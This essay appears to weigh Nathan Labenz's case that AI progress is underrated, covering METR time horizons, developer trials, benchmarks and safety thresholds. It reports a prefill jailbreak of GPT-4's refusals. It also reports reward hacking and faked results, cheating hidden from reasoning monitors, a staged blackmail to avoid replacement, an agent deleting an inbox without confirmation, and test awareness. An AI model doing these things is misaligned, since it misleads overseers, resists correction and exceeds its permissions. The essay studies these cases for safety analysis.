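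These measurements have become much less precise as the horizons have grown. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported in January that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks left that the best models couldn't do, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Labenz's forecast for the autumn was in that range.

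METR then built a new set with much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The times humans need for these tasks are mostly estimates, so the working-week figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation tried. Dividing a 40-hour week by 2.3 leaves about 17 hours, still slightly more than Labenz predicted.

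A horizon of a week is easy to overinterpret, however. It describes how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI works. Labenz confused the two himself when he said that a coding agent able to run for 200 minutes might be a new high point on METR's chart. The person is also someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and the tasks are well-specified software work that a computer can grade. The AI is also expected to succeed only half the time. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%.

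Late in 2024, Labenz admitted on the podcast AI Summer that AI progress had been slower than he expected. But by 2026 he believed that the singularity was near, and he explained why in *Success without Dignity?* on The Cognitive Revolution.

### The developers who were slower with AI

Torenberg raised an awkward piece of evidence, METR's 2025 trial of programmers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

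The developers took 19% longer to finish the tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Labenz called METR's result real but warned against generalizing from it. He said METR had tested AI where it was least able to help, in huge codebases that the developers already knew extremely well, and with models that were a couple of releases old by October. He is right on both points, and METR also warned that the result might not apply to other developers or later tools.

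Labenz's claim that the participants were "mostly novices" with AI tools is only partly right. Nearly all had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor. If inexperience were the main cause of the slowdown, the developers who had used Cursor should have done better than the rest, but METR found that they were slowed about as much. The one developer with more than fifty hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI, which fits Labenz's explanation but is only one case.

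He also suspected that people start the AI on a job, switch to social media and come back long after it has finished, and he wondered which applications the developers had open. METR had recorded their screens and did find more idle time when AI was allowed. But the developers also spent time writing instructions and checking and cleaning up the AI's output, and they accepted less than 44% of the code it suggested.

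METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it the following February. Developers returning from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most, so the trial probably understated the benefit. The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up supports Labenz, but developers' eagerness to use AI is weaker evidence than it seems, given how badly they had misjudged their own speed.

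### Benchmarks and real work

Newport's best remaining point is that post-training improves models mainly at particular kinds of task. METR's November report included some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on those. METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that the models had designed and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were improving. Faisal reported that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

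Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader version of the objection, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he puts the time horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as long. Some gap is expected, since employees who know a project well finish a job faster than METR's newcomers would, and real jobs are messier. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, which is harder to explain. If Naam is right, Labenz's forecast, which came true on METR's tasks, would have been badly wrong about real office work.

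Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. The best score had risen 24 points in the fifteen months after GPT-5, compared with 20 in the fourteen months before it. Small differences on the index mean little, since Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and the newsletter later put it at 169. Still, these scores don't look like a stall. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own version of the index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

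Epoch also gave models tasks from its staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade a person. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

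Both sides can use these results. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points above the best score reported three weeks earlier, so models were improving at real work too. But GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only 65%, no better than GPT-6 Astra had done in October, even though it roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can settle whether AI is "hitting the wall", because none has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for heat. This is a good reason not to argue over whether progress is exponential, or whether one leap equalled another. But refuting the claim that models stopped improving doesn't require such units, only a judgment that later models do more than earlier ones. Newport's milder prediction of incremental gains is harder to refute, because he didn't say how large an increment could be.

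Labenz expects AI's effects on jobs to end the argument. In his introduction to the episode on The Cognitive Revolution, he wrote that by 2027 or 2028 "labor market impacts will be undeniable". One of his examples was an agent from the software company Intercom that was resolving about 65% of customer-service requests, up from 55% three or four months earlier. If an agent resolves 65% of requests, the total has to grow nearly threefold to keep the same staff busy. At 90%, it has to grow tenfold. Labenz doubts that customers have that many more questions to ask. He thinks software jobs may last longer, because people might want ten times as much software.

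That forecast covers up to two more years, and it includes no figure for employment or wages that would count as undeniable. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Large job losses would not show that Newport was wrong about progress, because Labenz thought businesses could automate 50 to 80% of work over five to ten years even with the AI available in October 2025.

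## Why Labenz thinks underrating AI is a safety risk

Labenz argues about parrots and stalls partly because he thinks that people who underrate AI won't prepare for it. Introducing the October 2025 conversation on The Cognitive Revolution, he wrote that the most dangerous thing we could do was to "convince ourselves that we don't have anything major to worry about". He has given his reasons piecemeal over several years. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

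1. People misjudge what AI can already do, so they place abilities that exist today in the future. In an interview released in early 2024, Labenz told 80,000 Hours that "what they think is the future is actually here".
2. AI may cross dangerous thresholds, and people who aren't looking will miss them. He said this in the same interview.
3. Wrong beliefs about what is true lead to bad decisions about what to do. He argued this on The Cognitive Revolution in November 2023, during the dispute over whether language models generalize, and again in 2024 in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*.
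4. Preparing too early costs less than being unprepared. He made this point near the end of the October 2025 conversation.

### The board member who had not tried GPT-4

One of Labenz's stories about misjudging what AI can already do comes from OpenAI. He told it on his podcast in November 2023, days after the company's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. 80,000 Hours replayed it the following month.

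During two months of testing GPT-4 in 2022, Labenz came to think few people around him had noticed how good it was. An OpenAI employee asked him whether the model might be useful for knowledge work, when Labenz already preferred it to going to the doctor. Another tester reported no improvement over GPT-3. Models then needed carefully worded instructions, and Labenz replied to such reports with prompts that got much better results.

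OpenAI's safety work worried him more. The company gave the testers a "Safety" edition of the model that it expected to refuse harmful requests, but Labenz got past the refusals within minutes by writing the first few words of the model's answer for it. When he asked whether OpenAI had a plan for controlling this model's successors, staff said it did but they couldn't tell him anything about it. Friends in the field advised him to approach a member of OpenAI's board.

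The board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Labenz remembers the board member saying "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to", though he admits his memory may have changed with retelling. He urged the board member to try the model and to find out whether safety work was keeping pace. Soon afterwards, OpenAI removed him from the red team for talking to outsiders. The board member wrote that Labenz had been "guilty of indiscretions" and that the matter would stay internal.

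Labenz is the only source for OpenAI's side of this. Staff told him that he had seen an early part of a longer process, and the company's later conduct largely persuaded him. It launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and with safeguards that took some effort to break. It also promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. Labenz concluded that things had always been better than they looked from inside the red team. However, OpenAI disbanded the new team in May 2024.

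The story probably doesn't explain Altman's firing. Labenz guessed at the time that his warning had at most "planted a seed". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, noted that almost every party to the dispute denied it was about a specific disagreement over safety. Two years later, Labenz (2025) told technology managers in his talk *Superintelligence Scouting Report* that he still thought the red team was connected to the firing.

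The board member is limited evidence that people misjudge what AI can do now, because this was one person at one moment who hadn't tried the model. Nothing suggests that the board member thought language models were parrots. Still, if someone responsible for overseeing OpenAI hadn't used its best model, it would be surprising if most legislators had. The tester who saw no improvement is closer to what Labenz fears, because that person had used GPT-4 and underrated it anyway.

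### The thresholds

In the early 2024 interview, Labenz listed developments he thought people should watch for. One was new scientific discoveries. The others bear more directly on safety, and he returned to all of them in his talk to law students two years later.

| Threshold | Early 2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving users | He had never seen it while testing GPT-4 and had yet to study a few reports of it. | In tests, one model overwrote the results of a data analysis with its own answer. Another was supposed to train a model, but it copied the reference model instead, added noise and called that training. |
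| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it) | He did not think anyone had seen it. | Models recognized tests so often that he questioned what the results were worth. |
| Autonomy | Agents could plan and recover from errors, but not very well. | An agent could run a small vending business at a profit. On a set of real freelance jobs, the share of the pay that models could earn had risen from 8% to over 80%. |

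Labenz traces much of the deception to reward hacking, which means earning the training reward without doing what the developers intended. In an early example, OpenAI trained a program to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle and crash into things repeatedly because that earned more points than finishing the race. Coding models have similarly written tests that always pass. Sakana, a Japanese firm, announced that its AI wrote exceptionally fast code for graphics chips, but apologized days later because the system had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

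An obvious remedy is to read the model's written reasoning during training and penalize any plan to cheat. When OpenAI tried this, the cheating declined at first but later returned, and the model no longer wrote about it. The scoring still rewarded cheating and the penalty applied only to writing about it, so training favoured cheating without mentioning it.

Many of the more alarming cases come from scenarios that researchers built to provoke them. In one, Claude threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Labenz thinks people dismiss these results too quickly, but a staged test can show only that a model is capable of blackmail, not how often it would try it in ordinary use. Two of his 2026 cases happened outside the laboratory. After a volunteer who maintains a software project rejected an agent's contribution, the agent published an article attacking him. Another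 agent began deleting a safety researcher's inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Neither incident did much damage or clearly involved deception.

Labenz's own list of thresholds to watch also shows how easy it is to fall behind. When he named deception as one of them, the research group Apollo had already reported conditions under which GPT-4 would deceive its user. He knew about the report but still had it on his to-do list.

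Test awareness creates a harder problem, because it can mislead people who do test models. In an example Labenz showed in both his 2025 and 2026 talks, a model wrote in its reasoning that its situation seemed like a test of ethical behaviour. Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves in 1% of trials when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 95% of 1,000 trials, only 50 trials can expose the problem, and there is about a 60% chance that none of them will. Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better, but it makes good behaviour in that test weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

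### One task in ten thousand

Labenz expects two trends to continue. The tasks that AI can complete keep getting longer, and developers keep reducing each kind of misbehaviour without eliminating it, usually by two-thirds to 90% with each generation of models. He imagines a future in which someone can hand an AI three months of work, with perhaps a one-in-10,000 chance that it actively sabotages them. He says a couple of people at Anthropic told him this seemed about right.

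The number is illustrative, and nobody has measured such a rate. It is useful because it shows what happens when a small risk meets a large number of tasks:

expected harmful acts = number of tasks × chance of harm per task

If AI acts harmfully in one of every 10,000 tasks, a billion delegated tasks would produce 100,000 harmful acts. A billion tasks is one each for a billion people, roughly the number of users Labenz mentioned in 2025. If developers cut the rate by two-thirds while people delegate three times as many tasks, the number of harmful acts stays the same.

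As AI becomes more capable, each of its actions can also do more harm. A person can review ten minutes of an agent's work but can hardly review three months of it, and an agent with a bigger job usually needs access to more email, money or code. Someone who believes AI can only do small chores would therefore worry little about a failure rate of one in 10,000.

The total still doesn't measure severity, since "sabotage" could mean a faked software test or a stolen bank balance. Labenz gives no comparable rate for human employees, who also sometimes sabotage their employers. People can also add safeguards, and Labenz points to Redwood Research, a group that assumes models will sometimes misbehave and looks for ways to get useful work from them anyway, such as having one AI check another. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful acts would together miss 1%, leaving 1,000 of the 100,000.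 If both checks missed the same acts, 10,000 would remain. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute, told Labenz that he takes the possibility of such shared failures seriously.

### When it is better to be early

Labenz said in October 2025 that he would rather have people mock him because changes took twice as long as he expected than be unprepared when they came. This amounts to a comparison of expected costs. If preparation would prevent the whole loss, it is worth paying for when

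cost of preparing < chance that the danger arrives × loss if it finds us unprepared

If a possible loss is large enough, even a small chance of it justifies a good deal of preparation. Mockery does a podcaster little harm, and some public measures also impose little burden. In 2023 Labenz defended a White House order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model above a very high threshold of computing power. He thought it would affect perhaps ten companies. The order was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

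Other measures have far greater downsides. Labenz himself wants driverless cars on the road quickly because he thinks they would save many lives, and he complains that new antibiotics discovered with AI will take too long to reach patients. Erik Torenberg told him in 2023 that people easily see a death caused by a self-driving car but not the deaths that such cars prevent. Excessive caution about AI also leads to deaths that people don't easily see. Rules can also remain in force after the beliefs that justified them have changed, which is presumably why Labenz wants every AI rule to have an expiry date.

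Overrating AI also causes more direct harm. Labenz says it infuriates him when police arrest innocent people because face-matching software picked them out and nobody investigated further. Those officers trusted AI too much, as did anyone who gave an unreliable agent control of their inbox.

The comparison can also fail if warnings make the danger more likely. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 10. If preparation halves the damage but adds a certain loss of 2, the expected total falls to 7. But if warnings about powerful AI lead rivals to hurry and the chance doubles to 20%, the total rises to 12, which is worse than the 10 expected from keeping quiet. Labenz thinks a fear like this led a fellow tester to report him to OpenAI in 2022. He doesn't share that fear, and a private conversation with a board member seems unlikely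 to have sped anything up. Public warnings are riskier, since a forecast that AI will soon do weeks of work is also a reason to invest in it.

His argument therefore also assumes that people who rate AI accurately will become more careful. OpenAI's leaders hardly underrated AI. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that their stated goal was to build something more capable than humans at basically everything, but he didn't think they had the controls to make that prudent.

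### Sceptics who want regulation

Labenz has suggested that some scepticism about AI serves the political aim of avoiding regulation. His evidence in the 2023 dispute was a post on X that responded to the generalization study by predicting that the White House order would "only continue to look more foolish from here". He conceded that this might not be the view of everyone he had criticized. In *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz similarly charges that many people in the White House want the story of AI hitting a wall to be true. Such motives surely exist, but we can't tell from them whether a sceptical claim is correct.

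They also don't fit many of the best-known sceptics. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper responded that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, also complained that the letter's speculative dangers distracted from real ones. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they favour policies that would make society more resilient to whatever AI turns out to do, which is a form of preparation.

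A low opinion of AI's abilities affects which dangers people prepare for, even if it doesn't make them complacent. Labenz told the law students about a test in which the latest models worked from a phone photo of a laboratory experiment. On two of three tasks, they diagnosed the problem better than a randomly chosen PhD with relevant experience. A regulator who assumes that AI can't do this might still do a good job on biased hiring software, but would have little reason to ask whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

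Labenz answers the complaint about distraction by saying that both kinds of harm count. He directed this answer at Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper and who he thinks gives too little weight to unlikely catastrophes. Yet he praised her response to the generalization study. She wrote that if the result held for large language models, it was another reason to examine training data as rigorously as the models themselves. She treated a sceptical finding as a reason for more scrutiny, the opposite of what his political explanation would predict.

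Labenz's reply is about what people should care about, but the critics are complaining about what happens to people's attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. This supports Labenz on public opinion, but concern about catastrophe could still divert legislators' time and research budgets from immediate harms, because both are more limited than people's capacity to worry.

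### Fast adoption and a pause on larger models

Labenz has long summed up his policy as "adoption accelerationist, hyperscaling pauser". He wants people to use existing AI much more and developers to hold off on training vastly larger models. In 2024 he said on The Cognitive Revolution that companies could make AI more useful without raw scaling, for example by connecting it to search or letting it handle images.

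He has since become more willing to back restrictions publicly. In November 2023 he hadn't signed any of the public statements about AI, because he thought having to defend them would make it harder to stay open-minded. By early 2026 he had signed a call to ban superintelligence, though he admitted he didn't know what would count as superintelligence. That spring, on The Cognitive Revolution, he was slightly more optimistic about robustly good AI but still saw serious existential risks. In the show's *AI:AM Highlights* from early September, he said, "I feel like I've never been closer to calling for a pause."

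The two halves of the slogan are in tension. Faster adoption means people delegate more tasks to AI, which leads to more harmful acts at any given failure rate. That may be acceptable while each act does little damage, and Labenz has argued that releasing AI early lets society learn how agents interact before they become more powerful. The pause is meant to keep the damage small, but limiting model size might not do that. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 mainly through post-training, and Labenz links reward hacking to reinforcement learning. Developers could therefore make a model more capable and more prone to cheat without making it larger.
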